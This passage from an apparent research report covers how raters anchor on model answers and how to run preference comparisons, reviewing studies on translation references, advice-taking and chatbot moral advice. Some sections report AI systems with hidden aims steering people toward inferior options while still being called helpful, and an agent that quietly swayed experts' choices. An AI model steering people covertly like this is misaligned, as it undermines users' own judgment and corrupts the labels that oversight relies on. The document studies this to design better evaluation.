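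References also raised agreement between the AI judges, from 76.6% to 81.4%. Some of that rise may come from the judges seeing the same text, as with Schroeder and colleagues' annotators.

### When the reference becomes the anchor

In machine translation, raters have long scored a machine's output by comparing it with a person's translation, and researchers have studied how this reference affects their scores. Fomicheva and Specia (2016) concluded in *Reference bias in monolingual machine translation evaluation* that the reference strongly biases these raters. A year later, Ma and colleagues reanalyzed the same data and found no evidence of bias.

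In the original experiment, 25 people rated 100 machine translations from Chinese to English on a five-point scale. Five of them saw the Chinese source. The other 20 worked in four groups of five, and each group saw a different human translation. These 20 judged how much of the human translation's meaning the machine translation also expressed. If the reference affects scores, two people who see the same one should agree more than two people who see different ones. Average agreement was 0.197 between people who saw the same reference and 0.163 between people who saw different ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Fomicheva and Specia reported margins of error narrow enough to suggest that the gap is real.

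Ma and colleagues traced the narrow margins to mistakes in the calculation. The usual method redraws the data at random many times and records how much the result varies. The original analysis had redrawn it only 50 times, in samples that were too small, and reported too narrow a range of the variation. With these mistakes corrected, the margins overlapped. The four groups' average ratings differed by up to 0.76 points, but people who saw the same reference differed by as much as 0.97.

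Agreement was so low throughout that this experiment might have missed a real bias, so Ma and colleagues ran another. Crowdworkers rated the 100 Chinese translations and another 70 from English to Spanish. They compared each translation with an ordinary reference in one round and with a professional translator's edit of that same translation in the other. The edit should keep any wording that was acceptable. If raters unfairly marked down wording that differed from the reference, good translations would score well against the edit but badly against the ordinary reference.

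This rarely happened. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.885 for Chinese and 0.854 for Spanish, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlations for BLEU, an automatic measure that counts shared words and phrases, were only 0.399 and 0.588. The raters were evidently judging meaning rather than just looking for the same words.

Ma and colleagues make the stronger case, but it applies better to differences in wording than to differences in content. In one of their few exceptions, the machine translated "A straightforward man" as *un hombre sencillo* (a plain or simple man), while the reference translation was *un hombre sincero* (a sincere man). Ma and colleagues considered both correct, but raters who saw the reference marked the machine's version down. Two correct translations seldom differ this much in meaning, whereas two good replies to someone whose mother has dementia may recommend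 opposite things. Raters told to treat one of those replies as the standard would then mark down the other.

A reference can also lower the score of a better answer written by another person. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (Toral, 2020) reexamined a 2019 contest in which a Facebook system seemed to translate German into English as well as a person. Raters had scored the system's translation and a human translation by comparing each with a reference, which was a second human translation. The system's output was much closer to this reference (35.9 BLEU) than the competing human translation was (21.9 BLEU).

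Toral removed the reference and asked three people who knew both languages to rank all three versions. The two professional translators preferred the competing human translation to the machine's, by 46% to 34% and 57% to 35%, with the rest ties. They also preferred the competing translation to the reference, which had probably made it look worse because the two differed. This is weaker evidence than a controlled trial, since Toral also gave the evaluators more context and used only three. The third evaluator, who wasn't a translator, preferred the machine's version to the competing human one by 66% to 19%.

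#### References that are worse than the answers

A reference is a sensible standard only if it is at least as good as the answers under review. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) checked this using results from the same annual contest, in which experts had marked errors in both human and machine translations. In 2022 and 2023, a human reference ranked first for five of the six language pairs, but no human reference ranked first in 2024.

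| Language pair, 2024 | Rank of human reference | Reference segments with an error |
|---|---|---|
| English to German (two references) | 6th and 9th of 19 | 41.9% |
| English to Spanish | 8th of 15 | 18.6% |
| Japanese to Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 31.8% |

The researchers then added errors to references to test whether automatic scoring methods would detect them. When one name replaced another, such as Pablo Picasso for the painter Vicente Siso, every method failed to detect the error at least some of the time. Even the two best methods scored the same translation higher against the reference with the wrong name than against the correct one in about a quarter of cases. Such errors changed which system ranked higher in up to 8 of the 36 pairs among nine translation systems.

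The experiment didn't include human raters, who might notice Picasso. Kim and colleagues' review of earlier work also cites a study by Ma and colleagues as evidence of reference bias, although that study reported the opposite. But the rankings are a clear warning against treating a response as the standard just because a person wrote it. A rater's quick reply to a medical question could easily be less accurate than the model's. Other raters can reject that reply if the team shows it as a candidate, but they may use it to reject a better response if the team shows it as a reference. For questions with a factual answer, someone should check a reference before raters see it.

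### Separating the advice from the author

An unlabeled human-written response doesn't have the authority of a reference answer, but it may still look different from the model's answers. It may be shorter or contain a typo, while the model's have headings and a sympathetic first line. Raters and reward models can both respond to these differences instead of to the advice.

Raters often prefer the machine's writing. In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (Rosset, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), people compared ChatGPT's answers with the most popular human answers on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and preferred ChatGPT's 57% of the time. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the 2024 translation rankings suggest that the human writer's disadvantage has grown, at least for tasks where skill and accuracy matter most. AI judges may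 favor model writing even more. When Lyu and colleagues had them compare model answers directly with the human responses, every judge strongly preferred the model's.

The preference may be partly deserved, as ChatGPT's answers may have been more complete. But a rater who prefers a deflection because it reads better records the same preference as one who thinks it is right.

Reward models can learn the opposite bias. Rosset and colleagues trained one to predict which human answers on Stack Exchange got more votes. It gave low scores to ChatGPT answers that people rated highly. The researchers attribute this partly to the difference in style. The scores improved after they added training pairs with off-topic answers, and pairs in which ChatGPT wrote both answers but had good evidence for only one. Even large reward models trained on both human and ChatGPT writing could rely too heavily on the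 style or length of ChatGPT's answers.

In the dementia example, the problem becomes serious if people write all the truthful answers. If raters prefer those answers, the reward model may learn to favor short, informal replies, which could make the chatbot more informal without making it more honest. The reward model may instead learn to score truthful answers lower if raters reject the human-written ones as clumsy.

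The team can separate the two influences by having both people and models write both kinds of advice:

| | Recommends deflection | Recommends the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written | A | M |
| Human-written | D | H |

Suppose only 45% of raters prefer H to A, and only 35% prefer D to A. The first result looks like a slight preference for deflection, with a score gap of ln(45/55), or −0.20. The second gap is ln(35/65), or −0.62. A and D give the same advice, so the second gap must come from how they are written. Subtracting it from the first gives −0.20 + 0.62 = +0.42, which means about 60% of raters would prefer the truth if the answers were equally well written.

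This calculation assumes that raters penalize the human style equally for both kinds of advice. The team can check this by comparing H directly with D, and M with A. In this example, the truthful answer should win about 60% of the time in both comparisons. If the results differ a lot, the style penalty depends on the advice, and the team shouldn't rely on a single adjustment.

Few teams could produce four versions for every message, but a sample would show how large the effect of authorship is. The team can reduce that effect by giving human writers the same length and formatting rules as the model and correcting their spelling. Having a model polish their answers is riskier, because it may soften "tell her he died" into something closer to its own advice. There is a similar risk if a writer secretly uses a chatbot, because the answer meant to supply the missing position may be a third deflection.

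### Asking the model for more varied candidates

A cheaper option is to get the missing answer from the model itself. Zhang and colleagues argue that models have learned about a wide range of values but express only some of them by default. In their survey of 15,000 people in five countries, people's choices among answers varied far more than the models' own answers did. The models' answers in English covered only 41% of people's preferences. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, didn't reliably produce a wider range of values.

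Asking for variety worked better. Normally, a model writes each candidate separately, so nothing discourages it from giving the same advice four times. The researchers instead had it write all four at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this negatively correlated sampling, because each answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The table shows how often at least one of the four answers leaned toward a given set of values, averaged across the models.

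| Values | Written separately | Written together |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional (religion and established customs) | 15% | 60% |
| Survival (economic and physical security) | 30% | 53% |

The instruction didn't mention either set of values. In the training tests described earlier, one model given this instruction also gave much better results than ordinary answers from 21 models.

The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. For the first message of each conversation, annotators saw three answers that the model had written together and one ordinary answer. For each of 2,582 messages, at least ten people judged the same answers, so other researchers can see how much opinions differ. Annotators explained their choices in 44% of the comparisons.

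For most teams, this is a better place to start than human-written candidates. It costs almost nothing, and the same model writes every answer, which removes most of the difference in style. But 40% of the sets still had no answer that leaned traditional. A model may also write a weak version of a view it wouldn't normally express, and raters may then reject the view because of the writing. A person who would really tell the mother the truth might know how to phrase it and what to do when she cries.

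Showing raters varied candidates doesn't remove anchoring either. Raters who see four positions have more to choose from, but the model produced all four, and raters may not think of a fifth.

The team can use first judgments to find where it still needs human writers. Suppose the model writes four varied answers to the dementia question, two recommending deflection and two recommending the truth. Before seeing these answers, 20 of 100 raters write that they would say he is at work. None of the model's answers suggests this, perhaps because the model avoids advising people to lie. The team can then ask one of those 20 raters to write that answer and add it to the candidates for raters who haven't yet seen the question.

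## Showing the candidates and recording the final judgment

Once the rater has recorded a first judgment and the team has its candidates, the software can bring the two together. The reveal could go like this:

1. The rater submits the first judgment, and the software locks it.
2. The software shows all the candidates at once, in random order and without saying who wrote them.
3. The first judgment disappears from the screen, unless it is a list of considerations that the rater needs for checking the candidates.
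4. The rater fills in a blank form with a choice, a new verdict and a confidence rating.
5. The software locks this form too, then shows the old and new verdicts together and asks what made the rater keep or change the first one.

Raters should know in advance that their first answer will be locked and that they can give a different one afterwards. Fogliato and colleagues used a similar arrangement for the radiologists who judged first. These radiologists clicked a button to show the AI's output, and couldn't return to an X-ray once they had moved on.

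The team should also keep the first judgment away from the model. *What's Accessible Is Expressible* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) argues that people who think about a decision before seeking advice are more likely to reveal their own view when they ask, which can anchor the adviser. Similarly, if the model's prompt includes a rater's first judgment, such as "tell her the truth", the candidates may lean toward it. Generating the candidates before the rater starts is safest.

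Random order matters because raters may favor whichever answer they read first. Suppose 60% of raters would choose A if position made no difference, and appearing first adds five percentage points to an answer's share. If A always comes first, it gets 65%. If A comes first for half the raters and second for the rest, it gets 65% from one half and 55% from the other, or 60% overall. The software should store the order each rater saw so the team can measure the effect.

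For the question about the mother with dementia, the form could read:

> Here are two answers, in random order. Please read both before you choose.
>
> Which would be better for this person? Left / Right / Equally good / Neither is acceptable
>
> Having read them, what would you now advise this person to do? Your answer can be the same as before or different.
>
> How sure are you? Slightly / Fairly / Very

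Without the second question, the team often can't tell whether a rater changed their mind, for example when both candidates deflect. The new verdict answers the same question as the old one, so the team can compare the two directly.

The repeated confidence rating records changes that the verdict misses. A rater who keeps the same verdict but goes from slightly sure to very sure has also responded to the candidates. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* (Soll, Palley and Rader, 2022) distinguishes between revising a best guess and revising how likely the alternatives seem, and examines when advice makes overconfidence worse.

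### When raters defend what they have recorded

Raters who record their own judgment first can give the model's output too little weight, which is the opposite of anchoring on it. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call giving someone else's opinion less weight than one's own egocentric discounting. They measured how decision makers use advice in three studies, and treated the reputation an adviser builds up as the other main influence. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving other people's advice*, used a judge-advisor system, in which people made a judgment before and after getting advice, to infer how much weight they gave each opinion. They tended to favor their own. *Seeking advice*, which reports three later experiments, calls this underweighting of advice the most consistent finding in the field.

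One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own view but often see only the adviser's conclusion. Changing a recorded answer can also feel like admitting a mistake. Fogliato and colleagues list other obstacles that psychologists have identified, including reluctance to waste effort already spent and a tendency to look for evidence that confirms an existing belief. They also cite research in which people who reversed a decision regretted it more, even though reversals led to better outcomes.

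Discounting advice is sometimes rational. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, accepts that people in these experiments would do better if they took more advice, but argues that they bring habits from everyday life, where trusting others too readily can do serious harm. A rater who has seen a chatbot state falsehoods fluently has good reason to be cautious.

#### Judging before or after advice

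These experiments show that people who judge first use too little advice. Everyone in them judged first, so they don't show whether people who see the advice first use it better. *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) compared the two orders in five studies. People either formed an estimate, saw the advice and could then revise (independent-then-revise), or saw the advice before forming any estimate (the dependent sequence).

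People in the dependent sequence were less likely to finish close to the advice, even though they started from it. They adjusted away from it, a pattern that Rader and colleagues call the "push-away" effect and found in all five studies. In one study, people's confidence in the advice helped to explain the effect.

According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice*, people who made their own judgment before seeing advice were more accurate than those who saw the advice first. Bad advice influenced them less, and they didn't shift their judgments away from good, middle-of-the-road advice. Either order gave better results than no advice.

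In the 2021 trial on re-arrests in Pennsylvania, workers who answered before seeing the model's estimates ended up closer to them than workers who saw them immediately. The push-away effect may explain this odd result. The workers who answered first discounted the estimates, but the others may have shifted their answers away from them.

Both findings concern numbers, though, where a person can finish a little above or below an estimate of 40. A rater choosing between A and B can't move slightly away from A. The closest evidence for a choice between written answers is still Yan's trial with trainee teachers, in which judging first protected them from misleading recommendations.

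#### Keeping the first judgment visible or hiding it

Keeping the first judgment on screen helps raters remember what they wrote and notice when a candidate contradicts it. But it also reminds them of a position they may feel obliged to defend. None of these experiments compared showing the first judgment with hiding it, so the choice depends on whether the team is more concerned about raters missing contradictions or about raters defending their first answer.

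Raters are unlikely to forget a short verdict they wrote a few minutes earlier. Hiding it until after the final judgment removes one reminder to be consistent with it, and showing it afterwards lets them explain any change. A list of considerations has to stay visible because raters use it to check the candidates. If raters wrote a full answer, the team could hide it and later show it beside the chosen candidate.

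The form for the final judgment should always start blank, so that keeping the initial judgment takes as much work as changing it. In the radiology trial, the AI's output appeared on a page where the radiologists had already filled in their diagnoses, so they had to do extra work only if they changed a diagnosis.

### Weight of advice

Researchers measure discounting with the weight of advice, which they calculate, as *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* explains, by comparing the first and final judgments:

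weight of advice = (final judgment − first judgment) / (advice − first judgment)

Suppose raters use a scale from 0 (never acceptable) to 100 (always acceptable) to answer this question: "How acceptable is it to let the mother go on believing that her husband is coming home?" A rater answers 20, reads a model's critique that rates it 70, and finally answers 35. The rater moved 15 of the 50 points between the first answer and the model's, so the weight of advice is 15/50, or 0.3. The table shows other outcomes.

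| First judgment | Advice | Final judgment | Weight of advice | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70 | 20 | 0 | The rater ignored the advice or rejected it |
| 20 | 70 | 35 | 0.3 | The rater moved part of the way |
| 20 | 70 | 45 | 0.5 | The rater gave both views equal weight |
| 20 | 70 | 70 | 1 | The rater adopted the advice |
| 20 | 70 | 10 | −0.2 | The rater moved away from the advice |
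| 68 | 70 | 75 | 3.5 | The rater moved past the advice |

The last row shows a weakness of the measure. When the first judgment is close to the advice, a small change produces an extreme value, and when the two are equal, the formula divides by zero. A team should set these cases aside or report them separately.

Very different behavior can also produce the same average. The average weight is 0.3 if ten raters each move a little, with a weight of 0.3, or if three adopt the advice completely and seven ignore it. The team should therefore look at the whole spread of weights. It should also check whether the weights depend on how far the advice is from the rater's own estimate, since *Seeking advice* found that people gave more weight to advice that was further away.

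#### How much weight would be right

When a question has a correct number, the best weight for each opinion depends on how accurate its source is. Yaniv (2012) explains that averaging opinions partly cancels their separate random errors, so the average is usually closer to the truth than the individual opinions, provided the sources don't share much bias. People who already hold an opinion lose some of this benefit because they favor their own.

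Suppose a rater's estimates typically miss by 20 points, and the errors of the rater and the adviser are independent and centered on zero. If v is the weight of advice, the typical error of the final judgment is:

√((1 − v)² × (rater's error)² + v² × (adviser's error)²)

| Weight of advice | Typical error if the adviser also misses by 20 | Typical error if the adviser misses by 40 |
|---|---|---|
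| 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.2 | 16.5 | 17.9 |
| 0.3 | 15.2 | 18.4 |
| 0.5 | 14.1 | 22.4 |
| 1 | 20.0 | 40.0 |

A low weight of advice is not a fault in itself. A weight of 0.3 is too low when the adviser is equally accurate, though it still captures most of the benefit of averaging, and it is slightly too high when the adviser's errors are twice as large.

This calculation can't be done for the dementia question, which has no correct number. The measure can still show how far raters moved, but not whether they should have. It also requires the advice to be a single point on the scale. Two candidates that both recommend deflecting might both be near 70, but if one recommends telling the truth and the other recommends lying, raters have no single piece of advice to move toward.

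### When people give up a view they already held

People can also give a model's output too much weight instead of discounting it. In October 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported a trial of experts who worked with an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks. According to the company's summary, *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), the trial examined the common assumption that experts who delegate work to an agent still make the important decisions themselves.

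Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, recruited 50 people experienced in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect an action had. Each spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, evaluating an advisory program for a fictional farming cooperative. They then recommended extending the program to all farms or ending it. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the four decisions they had to make along the way:

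- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost
- which of two standard statistical methods to use for comparing farms
- whether to assess the whole membership or only the enrolled farms
- whether to weight the results by production or count each farm equally

Both options were defensible in every decision. For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor, and the participants didn't know this. The agent had instructions to make the best honest case for its side. It was also told to switch sides if the data clearly supported the other option, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial.

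On these four decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. So about 86% of participants chose an option when the agent favored it, and 14% chose it when the agent favored the alternative. The difference, 72 percentage points, is the estimated effect of the agent's lean.

The coin flips had a smaller direct effect on the final recommendation, 17 points, which was not statistically significant. But the direction the agent leaned on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. That analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that an agent can influence a conclusion through the steps that lead to it.

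#### Switching after taking a side

KIberblick reports that when the agent disagreed with participants who had already taken a side, they switched to the agent's side 60% of the time. People sometimes change their minds without any disagreement, so the researchers also looked at participants whose side the agent supported. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese report, says participants were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed than when it agreed. Together, the two figures imply that about 7% switched when it agreed.

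The coin flip decided whether the agent agreed with a participant, so the 53 points are good evidence that its disagreement caused people to switch. But nobody randomized whether participants took a side first. The agent stated its view before the participant had taken a side in 77% of the decisions. In the others, participants may have taken a side first because they had stronger views or knew the topic better. The trial therefore can't show whether asking everyone to commit first would have reduced the agent's influence.

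The gap between the 60% and the overall 86% overstates how much protection taking a side offered, because the 86% includes people who agreed with the agent from the start. The coin should have put the agent on the participant's side about half the time. If 93% of those participants stayed and 60% of the others switched, about 77% of the people who had taken a side finished on the agent's side. That is only about nine points below the overall figure, and the difference may reflect who chose to speak up. The number of cases was also small, since 50 people made four decisions each and could have taken a side before the agent spoke in only about 46 of those 200 decisions.

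The trial does support asking for a first judgment to get people to think about the decision at all. In 39% of the decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could ask for the user's view first or present the best argument for each option, but did not test either idea.

The researchers assigned the agent its lean, but ordinary models have leans too. Without an assigned lean, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Raters who see answers from such a model would all feel a pull in the same direction.

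In another experiment, recording a rating first didn't prevent large shifts. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a study by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people rated options in financial or emotional decisions before and after consulting an AI. Some of the AIs had a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option. These AIs raised the share of people who preferred an inferior option by up to 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios and 20 in the emotional ones, which included a fight with a close friend. Most people still called them helpful. Because everyone gave a rating first, the study can't show whether doing so reduced the shift.

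### Why the radiologists held on and the analysts didn't

The radiologists who judged first revised about 5% of the diagnoses on which the AI disagreed with them, far below the analysts' 60%. The two trials differed in many ways at once:

| | Radiologists | Analysts |
|---|---|---|
| What they had committed to | Provisional answers on a form with 33 possible findings | A side they had taken while working with the agent |
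| What the AI offered | A flag and a confidence score | Arguments for one option |
| Kind of question | Whether a finding was present | Which of two defensible options to use |
| Familiarity with the subject | It was their daily work | They knew the methods but not the subject |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | About 5% | 60% |

The agent's arguments probably matter most. A radiologist who saw no sign of a finding had only a number to weigh against that impression, whereas the agent could give an analyst reasons and answer questions about them. Changing was also easier for the analysts, because someone who switches between two defensible methods doesn't have to admit an error, and an agent that writes the code can carry out the change. A radiologist had to reopen a completed form and accept that they had missed something.

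Inexperience may also have contributed, since nearly a third of the analysts had worked in analysis for two years or less. The analysts also had some reason to trust the agent, because 凤凰网 reports serious flaws in 55% of analyses done without AI and only 6% of those done with it. Those results don't make the agent's randomly chosen preferences any better, but people may extend their trust in its coding to questions of judgment.

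These explanations are guesses, because neither trial varied the features separately. A preference comparison resembles both trials in some ways. Candidates contain reasons, and the dementia question has several defensible answers, so raters might switch as readily as the analysts did. But raters will also have written down a verdict, as the radiologists did, and they can't question the candidates. A team should measure its own switch rate rather than rely on either trial's figure.

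### Asking for a reason

A rater's reason for changing their judgment can show whether the change came from something the team would want to count. If a rater no longer favors telling the truth, "I hadn't realized she would grieve again each time" is a consideration that others can assess, but "The second one sounded more professional" is a comment on style and a poor reason for the change.

If only raters who change their verdict must explain why, changing it takes more work than keeping it, and some raters will keep theirs to save time. The team can instead ask every rater for a one-sentence explanation, or ask everyone who switches and an equal number who don't, without telling raters the rule. The question should also be neutral. "What made you keep or change your advice?" is better than "Why did you change your mind?", which sounds like an accusation.

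The reasons raters give are less useful for detecting the model's influence. In the Anthropic trial, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Herdagdelen and colleagues note that the agent may have persuaded participants, or they may simply have gone along with it.

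The form can reduce this problem by asking raters to highlight any sentence that affected their advice. The team can also compare the raters' reasons with the candidates' wording. A rater who writes that the truth would "reopen the wound", a phrase from candidate B, probably got the idea there. The idea may still be good, but the team shouldn't count it as independent.

### Turning two judgments into a training label

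A reward model normally needs one label for each comparison, but the protocol produces two judgments. Suppose candidate A recommends telling the truth and candidate B recommends deflection. Before seeing the candidates, 55 of 100 raters favor telling the truth, 35 favor deflection and 10 choose "I don't know". Afterwards, 15 of the 55 choose B and 3 of the 35 choose A, and the new verdicts of these 18 raters confirm that they changed their minds. Of the 10 who had no view, 3 choose A and 7 choose B. The switch rate excludes those 10, so it is 18 out of 90, or 20%.

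The table shows the label under different rules, along with the gap between A's and B's scores that would best fit it.

| Rule | Votes for A | Votes for B | Share for A | Score gap, r(A) − r(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judgments only | 55 | 35 | 61% | +0.45 |
| Final judgments only | 46 | 54 | 46% | −0.16 |
| Final judgments, leaving out switches | 43 | 39 | 52% | +0.10 |
| Second raters replace the 18 switches and split evenly | 52 | 48 | 52% | +0.08 |

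The raters' answers are the same in every row, but the choice of rule determines whether the reward model learns to favor truthful answers or deflections.

Using only raters' first judgments gives a label free of influence from these candidates, but it covers only the advice. Raters hadn't read A or B, so they couldn't object to a cold opening or a factual error. This approach also gives no label when both candidates recommend the same thing, and it discards everything raters learned from reading them. If a rater counts 60 days from March 1 to May 1, then sees a candidate's correct working and changes the answer to 61, the first judgment is wrong.

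If the team keeps only the final judgments, it gets real comparisons of the candidates that fit an existing training pipeline without changes. Asking raters to judge first can then help only through its effect on those final judgments. The team also cannot tell which labels depended on a rater changing their mind.

Once raters have given a first and a final judgment, storing both takes almost no extra effort. The team can train on the final judgments and use the first ones to decide which labels to trust. It could also train one reward model on each set and see which model better predicts answers that experts have checked.

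Assigning a second rater whenever someone switches their judgment after seeing the candidates concentrates extra effort where the candidates may have misled the first rater. The second rater should also record their own judgment before seeing the candidates, and should not see the first rater's judgments or reasons. For a factual question, they can check the claim that caused the switch. For the dementia question, they can only add another opinion, and if the same candidate persuades them for the same bad reason, their agreement will look like confirmation.

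Reviewing only the switches would also miss raters who wrongly kept their first judgment. Suppose a team has 1,000 comparisons with checkable answers. Raters switch on 100 of them, and 30 of those switches are mistakes. On another 50, they keep a wrong answer despite seeing the right one. A perfect review of every switch would correct the 30 mistaken switches but miss the other 50 errors. So the team should also have second raters check some cases where the original rater rejected a candidate's answer and kept their own.

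The software should automatically choose which cases get a second opinion, because raters who have just defended their own judgment may be the least likely to ask for one. When the radiologists who judged first disagreed with the AI, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion than those who saw its output from the start.

A team that stores both judgments could apply these rules:

| What happened | Label for training |
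|---|---|
| The verdict stayed the same and matches the chosen candidate | Use the final choice |
| The rater wrote "I don't know" and then chose | Use the final choice, marked as a view formed after the reveal |
| The verdict stayed the same but matches neither candidate | Use the final choice as a preference between A and B only, and record the missing position |
| The verdict changed because of a factual claim | Have a second rater check the claim, and use the final choice if it is right |
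| The verdict changed because of a new consideration | Use the final choice, and keep the first verdict and the reason with it |
| The verdict changed because of style, or without a clear reason | Leave the label out until a second rater has judged |

The last rule is the easiest to abuse, because a team could use it to remove preferences it dislikes. The team should write the rules before looking at the results, have someone who doesn't know which candidate won classify the reasons, and report how many labels it removed under each rule. If nearly all of the removed labels favored the same candidate, the team should publish the result with and without them.

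## Using these designs for moral and open-ended questions

The question about the mother with dementia has no agreed answer, so a team can't use accuracy to tell whether a rater who moved toward the candidates learned from a good reason or was merely anchored. Experiments on moral advice suggest some other ways to tell.

### Moral advice from a chatbot

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) used the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the "switch" version, someone can divert the trolley to a track where it will kill one person. In the "bridge" version, they can stop it only by pushing a stranger off a bridge to his death. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the researchers repeatedly asked it whether sacrificing one person to save five was right. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and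 sometimes against.

The researchers kept three answers on each side. They showed each of 1,851 Americans one of these answers, chosen at random, and then asked for a judgment on one version of the problem. Half the transcripts named ChatGPT as the source, and the others named a "moral advisor". The analysis covered only the 767 people who could later identify both the advice and its source. These people may also have taken the advice most seriously, so the effect across all participants could be smaller.

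The advice changed judgments in both versions, and in the bridge version it reversed the majority view. Telling people that the advice came from a chatbot made little difference. Eighty percent said they would have given the same answer without the advice. But the answers people said they would have given without it still leaned toward the advice they had read, so most were probably unaware of how much it had affected them.

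Because the researchers chose the advice at random, people's final views partly depended on luck. But each transcript also contained arguments, and it may be reasonable for someone who reads only one side's arguments to be swayed by them. To find out whether the arguments mattered, the same researchers repeated the bridge version with 1,269 people and deleted the arguments from half the transcripts, leaving only the recommendation (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*).

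| Experiment | Stated source | Arguments included | Said pushing was right, when advised to push | Said pushing was right, when advised not to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | ChatGPT | Yes | 63% | 25% |
| 2023 | Moral advisor | Yes | 72% | 17% |
| 2025 | ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| 2025 | ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| 2025 | Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| 2025 | Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |

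People were as likely to follow ChatGPT's advice without arguments as with them. Among those who followed it, people who had read arguments rated the advice more plausible (4.31 against 3.49 on a scale from 0 to 6). Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find dilemmas unpleasant, so they welcome any way to escape them and justify it afterwards.

This is the best evidence that people can move toward a model's moral view without learning anything from it. But it is less decisive than it looks, because the main argument on each side of the trolley problem is easy to guess. Someone told that pushing is right may immediately think of the reason, that it saves five people. Someone told only to deflect would find it harder to guess that the mother may grieve afresh every evening.

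#### Results that differ

Neither experiment had a group without advice. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024), a study in Japan, included one. Of the 111 people in that group, 50.5% approved of diverting the trolley and 22.5% approved of pushing the stranger. Another 1,814 people each received advice on one of four tasks, including the two trolley problems. Advice in either direction shifted answers about diverting the trolley, but Ikeda found no significant effect on answers about pushing the stranger, where the American experiments had found a very large one.

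Ikeda suggests that judgments based on strong negative emotions resist advice. Participants in the two countries also read different arguments, and Ikeda recruited the group that received no advice for a separate survey, so the cause is unclear. An effect measured on one moral question, or in one country, may not hold for a team's own raters.

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), a study in Moscow, found that it mattered whether a supposed AI gave reasons for its answers. The study gave 165 people 18 moral dilemmas. One group worked alone. Another answered on a video call after hearing actors who all gave the same answer. Two more groups heard a synthetic voice that they believed was an AI. The voice gave one group only its answer and gave the other a sentence or two of justification as well. On 12 of the dilemmas, the actors and the voice gave answers that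 most people would reject.

People who heard reasons conformed more than those who heard only the AI's answer, by 0.8 standard deviations, and about as much as those who faced the actors. The American result may differ because the advice was of a different kind. Both sides of the trolley problem have respectable defenders, so an unexplained recommendation for either is believable, whereas an unexplained answer that most people find wrong looks like a malfunction. Some participants in the Moscow trial did dismiss the AI as poorly trained, and they may have needed a reason to take it seriously at all.

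Venerina and colleagues also had everyone write down an answer privately after saying one aloud. In the group with the actors, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with only 2.6% for people who heard the AI's reasons. People had often pretended to agree with the other humans, but those who agreed with the AI seem to have meant it, so politeness is unlikely to explain why they moved toward the AI's answers. This doesn't show that the reasons were good, and the researchers worry that the justifications gave people a false sense of understanding.

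### When people gave their own view first

*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) had participants record their own judgments before they saw the model's argument, unlike the experiments described so far. In Japan, 56 young adults and 74 people aged 65 or over judged the switch and bridge versions of the trolley problem on a six-point scale and rated their confidence. An experimenter then reminded them of each answer and played a video of ChatGPT writing an argument against it. After reading the argument aloud, 32% reversed their judgment in the switch version and 37% in the bridge version.

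A recorded first judgment doesn't stop people from changing sides. But some would have changed without any argument, and Tamura and colleagues had no group that simply answered again. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which 8% to 20% of people changed their answers to such dilemmas when asked again. Subtracting these figures leaves roughly 12 to 29 percentage points to attribute to the argument. The true effect could be larger, because people who have just heard their own answer repeated are less likely to change it by accident.

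The result can be roughly compared with the American experiments. If people keep their view when the advice supports it, the share who reverse when it opposes them equals the share whose final answer depends on the advice they get. In the bridge version, that share was about 37% for people who judged first. In the American experiments, the equivalent figure for reasoned advice from ChatGPT is the gap between the two advice groups, which was 38 points in 2023 and 43 in 2025. Judging first therefore made no obvious difference, but the experiments differed in country, age group and arguments, and Ikeda's result shows how much those differences can matter.

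People who were less sure of their first answer were more likely to reverse it in the switch version, and people who found the judgment difficult were more likely to reverse it in both versions. General trust in AI didn't predict reversals. A team that wants to predict which raters will reverse their answers would learn more by asking how sure they are of them than by asking how much they trust chatbots.

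#### Changes that last

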